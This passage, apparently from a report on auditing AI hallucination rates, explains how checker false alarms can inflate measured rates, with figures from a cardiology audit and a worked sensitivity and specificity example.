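Most of the mistakes described so far make a system look better than it is. An audit can also make a system look worse than it is, and then the builder's lower estimate may be more accurate.

False alarms are the usual reason. Fewer than half of the checker's flags in the cardiology audit were true hallucinations, so a builder who disputed the raw count would have been right. Counting only items that the checker flagged repeatedly would have lowered the share of false alarms, but not enough. Of the distinct items flagged under just one of the four search set-ups, 26.0% were true hallucinations, compared with 56.4% of those flagged under all four.

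False alarms distort the comparison most for systems that rarely hallucinate. Suppose a builder estimates a rate of 1% for a system that hallucinates in 0.9% of responses, as GPT-6 Astra did under the narrow definition in *AgenticFinBench*. A checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 5.7% of its responses. An auditor who treated that figure as the true rate would report that the builder had underestimated the rate nearly sixfold, even though the estimate was slightly too high.
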